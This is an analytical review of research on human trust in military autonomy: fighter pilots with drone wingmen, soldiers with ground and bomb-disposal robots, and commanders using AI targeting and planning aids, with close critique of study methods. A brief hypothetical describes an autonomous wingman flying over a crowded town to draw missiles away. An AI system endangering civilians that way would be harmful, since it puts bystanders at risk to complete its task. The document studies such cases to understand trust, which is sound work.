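Participants flew four missions of up to 15 minutes each, in different orders. Each mission had five radar tracks, and participants had to attack the real targets and dismiss the decoys. The tablet combined the wingmen's sensor data into a confidence score for each track, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could open the data from individual wingmen to check the score. After each decision, the tablet showed them whether they had been right. On two missions, some fishing boats also turned hostile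 and participants had to fly around them.

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet as often as they liked, and the scale blinked if they went 45 seconds without a rating. Scielzo and Lin gave more weight to ratings that came soon after feedback, then compared two pairs of missions.

| Mission | Advice on the five tracks | Hostile boats | Average trust for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
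| 2 | All good | Yes | 3.82 (with mission 3) |
| 3 | Three good, then two bad | No | 3.82 (with mission 2) |
| 1 | Three bad, then two good | Yes | 2.37 (with mission 4) |
| 4 | All bad | No | 2.37 (with mission 1) |

Participants also followed more recommendations and identified more tracks correctly in the first pair.

The paper gives two versions of this schedule. The table above follows the text, but the paper's summary of the design lists mission 3 as bad throughout and mission 4 as two good recommendations followed by three bad ones. If the summary were right, people would have trusted consistently bad advice more than advice that began well, so the text is probably right. The paper's most interesting finding depends on the text being right.

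In the study, early accuracy anchored participants' trust in the system. They trusted it significantly more in mission 3 than in mission 1, although the missions differed by only one good recommendation. Trust did not differ significantly between missions 2 and 3, or between missions 1 and 4, so the change in accuracy partway through seemed to matter little. Trust appeared to reset with each new mission.

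The averages for the two pairs are weak evidence of anchoring. A participant with no anchor who rated trust at 4 after good advice and 2 after bad would average 3.6 for missions 2 and 3 and 2.4 for missions 1 and 4, a gap of 1.2 points. The actual gap was 1.45. The lack of a difference between missions 2 and 3 is better evidence, but a small study can easily miss a real difference. Comparing each person's ratings just before and just after the advice changed would be a more direct test.

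The idea is still plausible, because Hartzler and colleagues found something similar. Their participants rejected more good suggestions on missions that opened with poor ones (2.7 on average, compared with 2.1). An enemy could exploit such an anchor by letting a wingman classify the first few radars correctly, then switching on decoys.

The continuous trust rating did not significantly predict how well participants identified tracks or how often they followed recommendations. Scores on a trust questionnaire after each mission correlated with both (r = 0.41 and 0.48). But by then participants knew the result of every decision, so their answers may have reflected how well they had done. Good advice also raises both trust and accuracy, so the correlations can't show that trust improves performance. In the paper's discussion, both measures of trust are described as related to performance, but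 the results don't support this for the continuous rating.

In Mission 1, participants who reported higher workload followed fewer recommendations (r = −0.51) and identified fewer tracks correctly (r = −0.45). This hints at micromanagement, since bad early advice may have led them to do more of the work themselves while they were also avoiding boats. But they may simply have been too busy to do well, and no other mission showed a significant link.

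Immediate feedback probably made the ratings follow accuracy more closely than they would in combat. A pilot who attacks a radar may not learn that it was a decoy until after she lands, if at all. By then she may have trusted the same wingman with several more targets.

CAE USA, part of a company that makes training systems, funded the study and employs both researchers. The researchers recommend using the company's own trust rating to develop displays that adapt to the pilot. The rating clearly changed with the quality of the advice, but that doesn't show that a display that adapts to the rating would help pilots make better decisions.

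### One unreliable wingman among four

A pilot with several wingmen also has to decide whether one aircraft's mistake is a reason to trust the others less. In laboratory studies, people who see one unreliable device often lose trust in the reliable ones beside it, which researchers call the pull-down effect. A pilot with four drones could therefore feel she must watch all of them when only one is faulty.

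Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues tested this with 13 experienced fighter pilots, both serving and retired, in an immersive cockpit simulator. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes the experiment. Each pilot flew six scenarios with four wingmen, for a total of 24 wingman observations per pilot. Four scenarios included an unreliable wingman, and in the other two every wingman worked perfectly. The pilots watched for errors, reported unusual behaviour and chose one wingman to strike a ground target.

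The unreliable wingman did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the others. It did raise the pilots' workload, and pilots who trusted a wingman more reported less workload. This fits the account of micromanagement, though a faulty aircraft could lower trust and create extra work without one causing the other. The researchers also tried to help pilots judge the wingmen separately by giving some of them different types of names and suggesting that their abilities differed, but this had no clear effect.

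Lyons and colleagues attribute the pilots' resistance to their expertise and their familiarity with this kind of mission. That is a reasonable explanation, since a flight lead already has to judge human wingmen individually. But the pilots also had instructions to look for errors in each aircraft, which would encourage anyone to judge them separately. A comparison group of novices doing the same task would help separate the two explanations. Lyons stresses that this was one small study and needs repeating.

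Resisting the pull-down effect isn't always right, either. A damaged sensor on one aircraft is no evidence of a problem in the other three, but the Air Force's wingmen share core software, and a fault in it could affect them all. Suppose a healthy wingman makes mistakes on 2% of its tasks and one with a software fault on 20%. If the pilot sees one wingman make a mistake and thinks a bad sensor and a shared software fault are equally likely causes, she should expect the others to make mistakes on 11% of their tasks, halfway between 2% and 20%.

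The scenarios had no fault shared between wingmen, so judging each one separately was the right strategy. Another experiment could test whether pilots notice a shared fault. Updates make such a test more pressing, because Helfrich wants to be able to change mission autonomy overnight or between flights. A pilot's experience with the previous version may then be a poor guide to the new one, and a bad update could reach all four wingmen at once.

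### After a wingman behaves unethically

A wingman can also do its task well but unethically, for example by flying over a crowded town to draw missiles away from the pilot. Lopez, Textor and colleagues (2023), in *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming*, interviewed 14 US Air Force pilots about how they would react if an autonomous teammate behaved unethically.

The pilots saw themselves as something like parents to a machine that was still developing. They would feel responsible for what it did, and an unethical act might not reduce their trust in it. The same act probably would reduce their trust once they thought the machine had matured. To trust it again, they would want to understand how it had reached its decision, though they doubted they could. They would also expect it to indicate that it was improving or planned to improve.

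These answers concerned imagined teammates, and pilots might react differently after a real incident. *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming* had people work with a simulated teammate that committed ethical violations and then apologised or denied them. Neither response repaired trust, although participants still thought they could trust the teammate to do its tasks. A pilot might likewise trust a wingman to find radars but not to choose a route over a town.

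An apology from software gives the pilot no evidence about what it will do next time. A better way to repair her trust would be to show her which inputs led to the decision, tell her what the engineers changed, and let her watch the new version handle the same situation. The Air Force already does part of this. Helfrich's team uses a simulation that records the autonomy's commands and the inputs behind them, and reviews the results with pilots. He acknowledges that the simulation doesn't capture everything.

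A pilot who treats an autonomous wingman as a parent treats a child also takes a risk, because people on the ground suffer the same harm however mature she thinks the wingman is. If she considers it too immature to blame, she should give it narrower orders, such as a route that avoids towns.

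## Soldiers and ground robots: crew roles, trust and attachment

Soldiers often have to drive ground robots from a distance because the robots must cross ditches, mud and soft sand, whereas a pilot can leave most of an uncrewed wingman's flying to its software. A soldier may work with one robot for months, repair it and depend on it for safety, and some soldiers have become fond of theirs.

### Six soldiers and three vehicles

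In the summer of 2020, a platoon at Fort Carson, Colorado, fired live ammunition from robots in a US Army trial called the Soldier Operational Experiment. *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises* (Lacdan, 2020) describes two modified Bradley fighting vehicles that served as control vehicles, each with six soldiers, a 25 mm gun and cameras facing every direction. From inside, the soldiers controlled four robots built on M113 armoured personnel carriers and armed with machine guns. They could do this from up to 2,000 metres away, though not in dense forest.

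Brewer and colleagues report that four soldiers operated the control vehicles and eight operated the robots. Each control vehicle therefore had two soldiers to operate it and two more for each of its two robots. For each robot, an operator controlled movement, by hand or with the autonomous driving mode, and a gunner controlled the weapon.

An ordinary Bradley has a crew of three, including a commander. With two people per vehicle, one of them has to command while also driving or shooting. Sergeant Scott Conklin, one of the operators, told Lacdan that two people could handle the extra work, but that the frantic pace of working with the all-round cameras made the robots hard to operate.

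The pair running the control vehicle had the opposite problem, because they played little part in driving the robots or operating their weapons during gunnery. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the pair could guard the group or take over a robot's weapon when needed. The pair might also be best placed to command all three vehicles, since they had the most attention to spare.

### Good scores and low trust

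Army evaluators score each engagement out of 100, partly on how quickly the crew deals with its targets, and 70 is a pass. The four robot crews passed 23 of their 28 engagements.

| Crew | Engagements passed (of 7) | Total score (of 700) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 689 |
| 6 | 7 | 685 |
| 4 | 6 | 600 |
| 7 | 3 | 299 |

(Brewer and colleagues give Crew 3's total as 684, but its seven scores add up to 689, which fits the average they give.) Crew 7 had the least experience and was slow both to find targets and to destroy them.

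These scores are weak evidence about the robots' autonomy, because the soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand, even after substantial training. They also gave unenthusiastic answers to questionnaires.

| Average rating | Trust in cameras and similar systems (0–100) | "Trustworthy" robot (1–7) | Robot's autonomous ability (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot operators | 26 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Robot gunners | 51 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
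| Control vehicle operators | 52 | not asked | not asked |
| Control vehicle gunners | 43 | not asked | not asked |

The operators rated the robot's autonomous ability about as low as they could. The average and spread of their ratings fit seven answers, six of them the lowest possible and one a 4. The gunners' averages fit six answers. Only eight soldiers operated robots, so some of them probably answered more than once, and the table records only a few people's opinions.

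Those opinions may have been well-founded. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who directed the Army's work on new combat vehicles, called the robots' ability to spot enemies "exceptional". But their sensors couldn't tell a shallow puddle from one eight feet deep, and Sergeant Matthew Morris said he needed a better view down steep slopes to keep a robot from overturning. An operator who uses the cameras to drive has good reason to trust them less than a gunner who uses them to find targets. This would be functional specificity, in which each soldier judges the part of the system he depends on. But Brewer and colleagues don't compare the ratings with how often the equipment failed, so they can't show whether trust was too low or about right.

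Soldiers may also have driven by hand for reasons other than distrust. For safety, the Army limited the robots' speed in autonomous mode. Suppose a robot can travel at 20 kilometres per hour under manual control but only 8 in autonomous mode. A 600-metre trip to a firing position would take 108 seconds by hand and 270 seconds in autonomous mode, so a crew in a timed exercise would drive by hand even if they trusted the software completely.

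The gunners rated the autonomous driving badly although they never used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest the gunners may have picked up the operators' opinion. If so, one bad week with a new system could turn a whole crew against it, including members who have never used it. It would help to ask soldiers what they have seen the robot do as well as how much they trust it.

In reviews after the exercises, the soldiers blamed their caution on safety worries, unreliable equipment, and displays that didn't make clear what had gone wrong. Brewer and colleagues don't report how trust changed over the month, so their data can't show whether fixing these problems raised trust. They also analysed what crews said during four gunnery runs. Words about seeing and hearing made up 6–8% of the talk in most runs and about 4% in the run with the lowest score. This difference may be a result of good shooting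 rather than a cause, since a crew that finds more targets has more to report.

The Army planned a larger test at Fort Hood, Texas, for the 2022 fiscal year, with three platoons, a drone and target-recognition software. Before that, infantry at Fort Benning, Georgia, worked with four lighter robots for a month in late 2020. The Army's own account, *‘Game Changer’ for RCVs at Fort Benning*, reports that people were calling the robots "game changing". The Fort Carson experiment is a good reason to want more evidence than such praise. Roque (2020) quotes Coffman calling that experiment "100% successful because we learned", although the crews had a very low opinion of the autonomy.

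### What bomb-disposal operators told Carpenter

Bomb-disposal teams have used robots in combat for much longer. Their robots have little autonomy. An operator drives the robot up to a suspected bomb, looks at the bomb through the camera and tries to pull it apart with the robot's arm. For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel about working with the robots. She recruited most of them through social media and personal contacts, and all had trained with robots and used them in the field. Each filled in a short questionnaire and then talked for about 40 minutes. Among other things, she asked how the team divided tasks with the robot, how they felt about the one they had worked with longest, and, twice, what a robot is.

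All 23 defined a robot as a tool or a machine. Many also named their robot, called it "he" or "she", or talked about it as a pet. An Army sergeant whom Carpenter calls Brady named his robot Elly and coaxed it with "C'mon honey" while he took bombs apart. Connor, another Army sergeant, named every robot he worked with. His crew slept in their truck with the robot in the centre aisle, and a junior soldier called it Danielle "so he'd have a woman to cuddle with at night". When a bomb destroyed Danielle, the crew voted on a name for the next robot.

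Much of this was joking, and the operators knew it. After a robot blew up in Iraq, somebody put up a sign with the operator's name and the words "Why did you kill me? Why?" But some of the feeling was real. Jed, a Navy senior chief, said he felt angry at losing the robot, which he called a "poor little fella," and a little melancholy, but also happy that the bomb had hit it and not his team.

Operators regard the robot as a tool but sometimes treat it as something more, which Carpenter calls the Robot Accommodation Dilemma. She found three versions of this dilemma: some operators saw the robot as an extension of themselves, some as a mascot or animal, and some as a humanlike companion.

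The operators were also often annoyed with their robots. Aaron, an Army sergeant, said the most common feelings were anger and frustration, because a robot would lose its radio link or start spinning in circles for no apparent reason. Mino, from the Air Force, never had much confidence in his. Simon, a Marine, warned that a robot is only as good as its operator and that anyone who doesn't know its limitations is in trouble.

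The operators generally said that danger to a robot didn't affect their decisions. Brady answered "yes and no". He would always rather lose a robot than a person, but each robot had its quirks, and after four months with one he didn't want to learn another. Carpenter's sample can't show how common any of these feelings are, and people may not know, or may not want to admit, that affection has influenced a decision. Her interviews are much better evidence of what such a relationship can be like.

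### Liking, human traits, attachment and trust

It helps to distinguish between nicknaming a robot, loving it and trusting it, though news reports often treat a nickname as proof of love and love as proof of trust. In Reason's *Do Androids Dream They Hear Electric Men and Monkeys in the Jungle*, for example, Sergeant Michael Maxson, an operator with the 737th Ordnance Company, recalls a robot called Sgt. Talon. His team always wanted it as their main robot because it always got the job done, which is trust based on performance. They also promoted it to staff sergeant and gave it three "purple hearts", which suggests that they liked it. Then it broke down on a mission, and an explosion destroyed the robot they sent in its place. Maxson said it was as if Sgt. Talon had known that something bad would happen.

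By that account, a breakdown counted in the robot's favour. He may have been joking, but a crew that really explained failures this way would keep trusting a robot however often it broke down.

| | What it means | An example | A way to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | Being glad to have the robot | An Army team leader liked robots "a lot" and also listed their faults | Ask |
| Seeing human traits | Describing it as if it had a mind or personality | A broken robot "knew" about the bomb | Ask what it would do in a situation it has never met |
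| Attachment | A bond with one robot that an equally good replacement would not satisfy | An operator wants his destroyed robot back | Offer a replacement that handles in the same way |
| Trust | Expecting it to help when the outcome is uncertain | Mino had little confidence in his robot | Ask how often it will succeed, then count |

A replacement robot has to handle the same way as the old one because of Brady's point about quirks. An operator who refuses a new robot may only want to avoid relearning the controls.

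Seeing human traits in a robot is probably the most likely of the first three to distort trust, because it changes what people expect the machine to do. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, give the example of a rescuer who imagines a robot as a loyal friend, like a trained dog, when it only runs a simple loop of observing, deciding and acting. Unlike a dog, which might come back for an injured handler without an order, a robot will do so only if someone has programmed it to or drives it there. They recommend correcting such ideas before the mission by teaching the team how the robot makes decisions and where it may fail.

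### The robot called Scooby-Doo

The best-known story of attachment is about a bomb-disposal robot in Iraq that its operator named Scooby-Doo. An early version appeared in a February 2006 United Press International article, *iRobot's PackBot on the front lines*. The robot's camera head carried a check mark for each bomb it had disarmed. After an explosion destroyed it, the operator carried it to a repair shop, cradling it, and asked whether anyone could fix it. The article quotes executives of the manufacturer, iRobot, but doesn't identify anyone who saw this happen.

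The following year, a named witness, Ted Bogosh, gave an account in a *Washington Post* article, which Hills quotes in *Robots Are a Soldier's Best Friend*. Bogosh said he was running the robot repair shop at Camp Victory, near Baghdad, when a bomb-disposal technician brought in the remains of a robot called Scooby-Doo in a small box. The largest piece was the head, with the robot's record painted on its side. The technician was visibly upset and wanted Scooby-Doo back rather than a new robot.

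Other evidence supports the setting. *Saving Robots to Save Battlefield Lives* (Trevino, 2007) describes technicians at the Camp Victory workshop rebuilding damaged robots from surviving parts, so asking for a repair was less strange than it sounds. Singer, who writes about military robots, photographed what was left of Scooby-Doo at iRobot's offices. The account is well supported for a war story, because the robot existed, a bomb destroyed it, and a named Marine remembered its operator's distress.

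The operator's motives are less certain, because these accounts don't give his name or his own explanation. Gizmodo later added that the operator thought of Scooby-Doo as part of the team, and included dialogue that isn't in Bogosh's account. He may have been grieving for the robot, shaken by an explosion that could have killed him, or both.

### Robot funerals

The evidence for robot funerals is weaker. A 2013 University of Washington news release about Carpenter's research, Armstrong's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, quoted her saying that operators would call a robot a tool and then add "poor little guy", or "they'd say they had a funeral for it". The section of her dissertation about attachment has no such account, and the nearest thing in it is the joke sign.

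The release set off discussions on Reddit. A user called mastersterling reported there that one robot had received a 21-gun salute, according to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *when robots get 21 gun salutes* (2013). Schroeder quotes the comment in *Soldiers on Reddit talk about relationships with their robots*. In it, the user places the funeral at Taji, a base in Iraq, and says the robot also got a Purple Heart. The robot was a MARCbot, a small remote-controlled machine with a camera on an arm.

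Later accounts expanded the story. The Christian Science Monitor reported as fact that soldiers had honoured robots with "21-gun salutes", in the plural. *The Professor of Robot Love*, from the Center for the Study of the Drone, credited Carpenter's study with revealing that soldiers often "even fall in love with their robots" and hold funerals for them. A detailed retelling in Sapiens describes a bugler playing "Taps" for a robot named Boomer while a soldier fires volleys, and dates this to 2013. The date is probably a mistake, since US forces had left Iraq at the end of 2011 and 2013 is the year of the Reddit comment.

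Soldiers may well have held something like a funeral for a robot. Live Science's *Real Soldiers Love Their Robot Brethren*, based on interviews with Singer and others, already mentioned one in 2009. There is better evidence for lesser ceremonies. Macmillan (2010) reports that units sent many destroyed robots home draped in American flags, with letters explaining how they were destroyed, and quotes a letter about a robot named Gordon. Maxson described his team's mock medals under his own name. But the story of the 21-gun salute depends on one comment by someone using a pseudonym, and a named witness or a dated photograph would be stronger evidence than all the retellings.

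Even a well-documented funeral for a robot would not prove much about attachment to the machine. Soldiers who have spent months sleeping in a truck may hold one because they find it funny, are bored, or want to mark a day when a bomb went off without killing anyone.

### Risking a life for a robot

Carpenter told Armstrong she worries that an operator who feels attached to a robot may hesitate to send it into danger. More alarmingly, he may go into danger himself to save it. Live Science repeats a story from Singer about a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a disabled robot. The story is second-hand, and even if it is true, it doesn't establish whether the soldier was attached to the robot or needed it.

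Recovering a robot could make sense even without any attachment to it. Suppose the run carries a 2% risk of death, the team has no spare, and it expects to deal with ten bombs before a replacement arrives. If approaching each bomb on foot carries a 1% risk of death, the chance that one of the ten kills somebody is almost 10%, so running for the robot is safer. If there is a working spare in the truck, the team gains very little from the run, and affection becomes a more likely explanation. Knowing whether the team had a spare would make Singer's story much more informative.

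Several of Carpenter's operators looked after their robots partly to protect themselves. Wade, who named his robot Fido, kept its batteries charged and stored it carefully because if anything happened to it, "it was your turn". When Jed lost a robot, his first thought was that he was now closer to having to get out of the truck.

Most of the evidence about behaviour suggests that operators do not hold robots back from danger. Rashad, an Army sergeant, said that teams use robots because the robots are expendable. The repair shop at Camp Victory had a supply of wrecked robots because operators kept sending robots up to bombs. Operators may still have hesitated occasionally, since nobody recorded whether they sometimes waited a little longer or chose another method.

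In one case, sympathy apparently did change a decision. Hills mentions an Army colonel who stopped a test of a centipede-like robot, designed to clear mines by stepping on them, because he found the test "inhumane". Stopping a test has much less serious consequences than sparing a robot in combat, where a person might have to take its place. But the case suggests that a robot's shape and movements can affect even someone who has no history with it, which designers of legged robots should bear in mind.

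There is better evidence for a more ordinary danger, which is that people have to go near a bomb because the robot failed, whatever they feel about it. Jeremy, an Army team leader, explained that robots sometimes lose their radio link, get stuck or become tangled in the line used to set off a charge, and then someone may have to walk out and fetch them. Better radios would probably do more to keep soldiers away from bombs than discouraging them from giving robots nicknames.

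A simulator study could test whether attachment makes operators reluctant to risk a robot. Operators would train for several weeks with one robot and then face a dangerous task with either that robot or an identical one they had never used. If they took longer to send the familiar robot, or more often sent a simulated teammate instead, attachment would be affecting their decisions. The study should include trials with and without a spare robot, because operators might also hold a robot back simply because they could not replace it.

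### Wounded passengers

Armies also use ground robots to carry people. Ukrainian units, for example, have used them to bring back wounded soldiers as well as to deliver supplies. Unlike the operator, a wounded soldier can't drive the robot, may be unable to climb off, and may never have seen one before.

Webb and Hunt discuss "swift trust", the provisional trust that people extend when a team forms at short notice. This trust depends partly on what people already know about whoever supplied the robot. A wounded soldier who knows nothing about the robot may still climb onto it if he trusts the unit driving it by radio to keep driving, and to come for him if the robot stops.

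The article about the PackBot describes a despondent man who was holding himself hostage and became comfortable talking through the robot's radio. He asked it to bring him a telephone and later a cup of coffee, and the coffee contained a drug that knocked him out. The robot worked perfectly, but he had misjudged the intention of the people controlling it. In Lee and See's terms, he had good information about the robot's performance but none about its purpose.

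Whether a casualty should accept evacuation by robot depends on the alternative. Suppose he has an 80% chance of surviving a trip by robot, and a 70% chance if he waits until dark for four stretcher-bearers, each of whom would run a 5% risk of being killed. The robot is safer for him and spares the bearers that risk. But if he thinks the robot gives him only a 60% chance, he will prefer to wait, which puts both him and the bearers in more danger. Telling him how many of the robot's recent trips succeeded could help more than telling him to trust it.

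A good record with cargo isn't enough to trust a robot with casualties. If a robot carrying water gets stuck under fire, its operator can abandon it and send another. If it is carrying a casualty, someone has to decide whether to go out and get him, and he may be in a more exposed place than where he started. The unit should decide before the trip who would go and how long they would wait, because a wounded soldier can reasonably want to know both before he agrees to be strapped in.

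## Commanders and AI decision aids

Unlike a ground robot stuck in a ditch, software that ranks targets or drafts a plan can fail without anyone noticing, because a bad recommendation often looks like a good one. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that AI errors now tend to be plausible but false outputs rather than obvious breakdowns.

Armed forces already use such software on a large scale. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, for example, has used the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data to identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000.

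A commander may see a ranked list of 40 targets that shows only each target's name, location and score. The third target's place on the list may depend on a single week-old phone signal, which she cannot see. If she approves that target and the score was wrong, she has made what researchers call an error of commission. If the software left an enemy battery off the list and she therefore does nothing about it, she has made an error of omission. Approving each target gives her a chance to catch the first kind of error, but it doesn't help her notice a target that isn't listed.

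Software can steer a commander's decisions even when it recommends nothing. Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a system that merges sensor feeds into one shared picture, though they add that any information a person assesses may influence a decision. A commander can ask a staff officer what he left out of a summary, but may not be able to ask the software.

A commander, like a pilot who has attacked a decoy, may not learn of a mistake until much later, if at all, so she has poor evidence of how well the software performs. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, notes that people sometimes trust AI by proxy, after watching how others use it. If nobody on a staff questions the software's list, a newcomer may take their silence as evidence that the list is good.

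### An aircraft-recognition test in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how about 9,000 adults respond to advice on a military identification task. The participants lived in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. They had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. The test went as follows:

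1. Participants practised on five clear pictures with no time limit and learned after each whether they were right.
2. They then classified ten aircraft with some features partly or entirely hidden, and had 7 or 10 seconds for each.
3. After most answers, a teammate gave a recommendation. The instructions described the teammate as an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.
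4. Participants kept their first answer or changed it.

Participants changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, harder pictures raised that rate by about 3.5 percentage points. Telling participants that the AI had been extensively tested raised it by only 1.7 points.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how a person's background in AI affects their reliance on it. They scored each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it, and combined the three scores into an index. The table shows the estimated chance that a person would change an answer after receiving advice from an AI.

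| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Their explanation is that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little are overconfident in it, and people who know more have learned its limits. If they are right, a short introductory course could make a staff officer more likely to accept bad advice.

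The rise in the curve is better supported than the fall. Only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the estimate for the most knowledgeable is based on few people. The paper's equation for the combined index gives 16% only at a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.86, where it gives about 19%. By that estimate, the people with the most AI background changed their answers about as often as the people with none.

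The curve also counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it has the same weakness as an agreement score. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, so on average they had little to lose by taking advice.

None of this research tested serving officers. Horowitz and Kahn argue that fairly junior personnel would do this kind of identification and that there is no reason to expect the public to do it differently, but their later work suggests otherwise.

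### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets started out much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice pictures right against 52% for the public.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than is warranted, in the easier trials, where people could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%. The advice was wrong in only about half of the trials, so cadets followed roughly 8% of wrong recommendations and the public 18%.

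Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did (in 44.4% of trials against 45.1%). They conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't make them more willing to take good advice. That conclusion is doubtful because they seem to have counted trials they meant to exclude. They say they included only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, which should be about half of the trials with AI advice. But they count 516 cadet trials, which is almost exactly the number in which cadets got any AI advice in the easier rounds (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% ≈ 519).

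If so, a cadet who gave the right answer, heard the AI agree and changed nothing was counted as rejecting good advice. If not, the cadets rejected almost nine in ten right recommendations, which is hard to believe. This problem doesn't affect the finding about wrong advice, because anyone who switched to a wrong answer must have disagreed with the AI at first.

Cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" (8.5%) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%), and it made almost no difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible, but in this experiment both advisers were wrong equally often, so the cadets were responding to a label unrelated to accuracy.

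Training may explain why cadets resisted wrong advice, though Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets' advantage remained after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, AI background, and trust in AI. But the public took the test in 2022, before chatbots were common, and came from nine countries. The cadets also haven't yet commanded anyone in combat.

### What officers say they would trust

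Lushenko surveyed more experienced people, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, in which he described imaginary systems and varied their features at random to estimate the effect of each feature. Each officer rated nine systems from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, and the last column below shows his estimates on the original scale.

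| Change in the system | Effect on trust (0–1) | In points on the officers' scale |
|---|---|---|
| The most civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 | −1.2 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 | +0.4 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 | +0.4 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a person | −0.09 | −0.4 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 | +0.3 |
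| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 | +0.2 |

Trust did not clearly depend on whether the system was on the ground, in the air or in space, or on which other countries had it. Several officers wrote that they distrusted systems without human oversight, but the average trust rating for fully autonomous systems was 0.59, a little above the midpoint. Trust fell below the midpoint only when civilian deaths were at their highest.

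Civilian deaths had a large effect on officers' trust, but the survey told officers how many civilians a system had killed before asking whether they trusted it. A commander choosing a target has to decide whether to trust the software before she knows the result, so the survey partly measured whether officers approve of good outcomes.

It is also uncertain how well these ratings apply to a headquarters. Lushenko presents them as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers read about Army forces adopting a new technology in a large war. *Trust but verify*, his Modern War Institute account of a survey with the same nine-attribute design, describes that survey as a test of willingness to work with AI on the battlefield. He argues that senior officers probably use similar criteria at every level of war, which is reasonable but untested here.

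A different study of war-college officers did vary the level of decision, combining tactical or strategic decisions with human or machine oversight, according to CryptoRank's *US military shaping the future of warfare*. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers may sign off on systems they distrust. In any approval procedure, a signature may therefore be weak evidence that the officer trusts the machine.

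Cadets, whom Lushenko and Robert Sparrow studied in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), seem to have similar reservations. Lushenko's later paper cites the study as evidence that military personnel distinguish AI on the battlefield from AI in the war room, and don't want to hand decisions over to machines entirely.

### Planning against the clock

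In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of experiments to test whether advice from AI decision aids is any good, which surveys can't show. The series is called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the first sprint, held in Las Vegas in April, software developers built tools alongside serving battle managers, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. ExecutiveGov describes a first phase in which battle managers worked through a combat scenario with only their existing tools, to set a baseline.

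Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that in the second sprint, in August, machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people alone. The U.S. Department of War says that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the tools were about as accurate as people.

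With about 300 solutions per problem, a commander who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to look through them. In one case, 70% of recommendations were valid, and the department says a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. Among 300 options, that change would cut the invalid ones from 90 to fewer than 30, which is still too many for a commander to rely on a quick glance.

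The third sprint, in autumn 2025, compared whole plans, which the military calls courses of action. Indian Defense News' *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners* (2026) reports that it involved tools from six developers and planners from the United States, Canada and Britain. Their tasks included planning airstrikes, rerouting aircraft after damage to a base and defending a disabled ship. The U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management* gives these results:

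| | Time to produce plans | Share of plans judged viable |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Under 1 minute | 97% (best tools) |
| People | About 19 minutes | 48% |

The difference in speed is large and easy to measure. The difference in quality is harder to interpret because the comparison is between the best tools and people in general. If six tools averaged 75%, one could still reach 97%, and the best human team may have done much better than 48%. It is also unclear who scored the plans, or whether the scorers knew which ones came from a machine. Colonel John Ohlund, who announced the results, directs the Air Force team that ran the experiments.

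More importantly for trust, the table compares machines with people, but in a headquarters people would choose among the machines' plans. The staff could do worse than the best tool alone if they chose badly, or better if they caught the bad 3%.

### Does human approval catch the machine's mistakes?

Armed forces often answer worries about AI advice by promising that a person will approve it. Approval protects against a wrong recommendation only if the person has time to consider it, information that doesn't come from the machine, the skill to judge it, and the freedom to refuse it. If each of these four conditions held for 80% of wrong recommendations, independently of the others, all four would hold for only 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the person had independent information in only 20% of cases, all four would hold for about 10%.

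Some decisions leave commanders time to check the software's work. If software writes a plan in one minute instead of 19, a commander could spend ten minutes checking it and still finish eight minutes sooner. She can also reject plans more freely than the earlier calculation about overrides suggests, because if she rejects a good one, she waits only another minute for the next. But this works only if her headquarters spends some of the saved time on checking instead of on more strikes.

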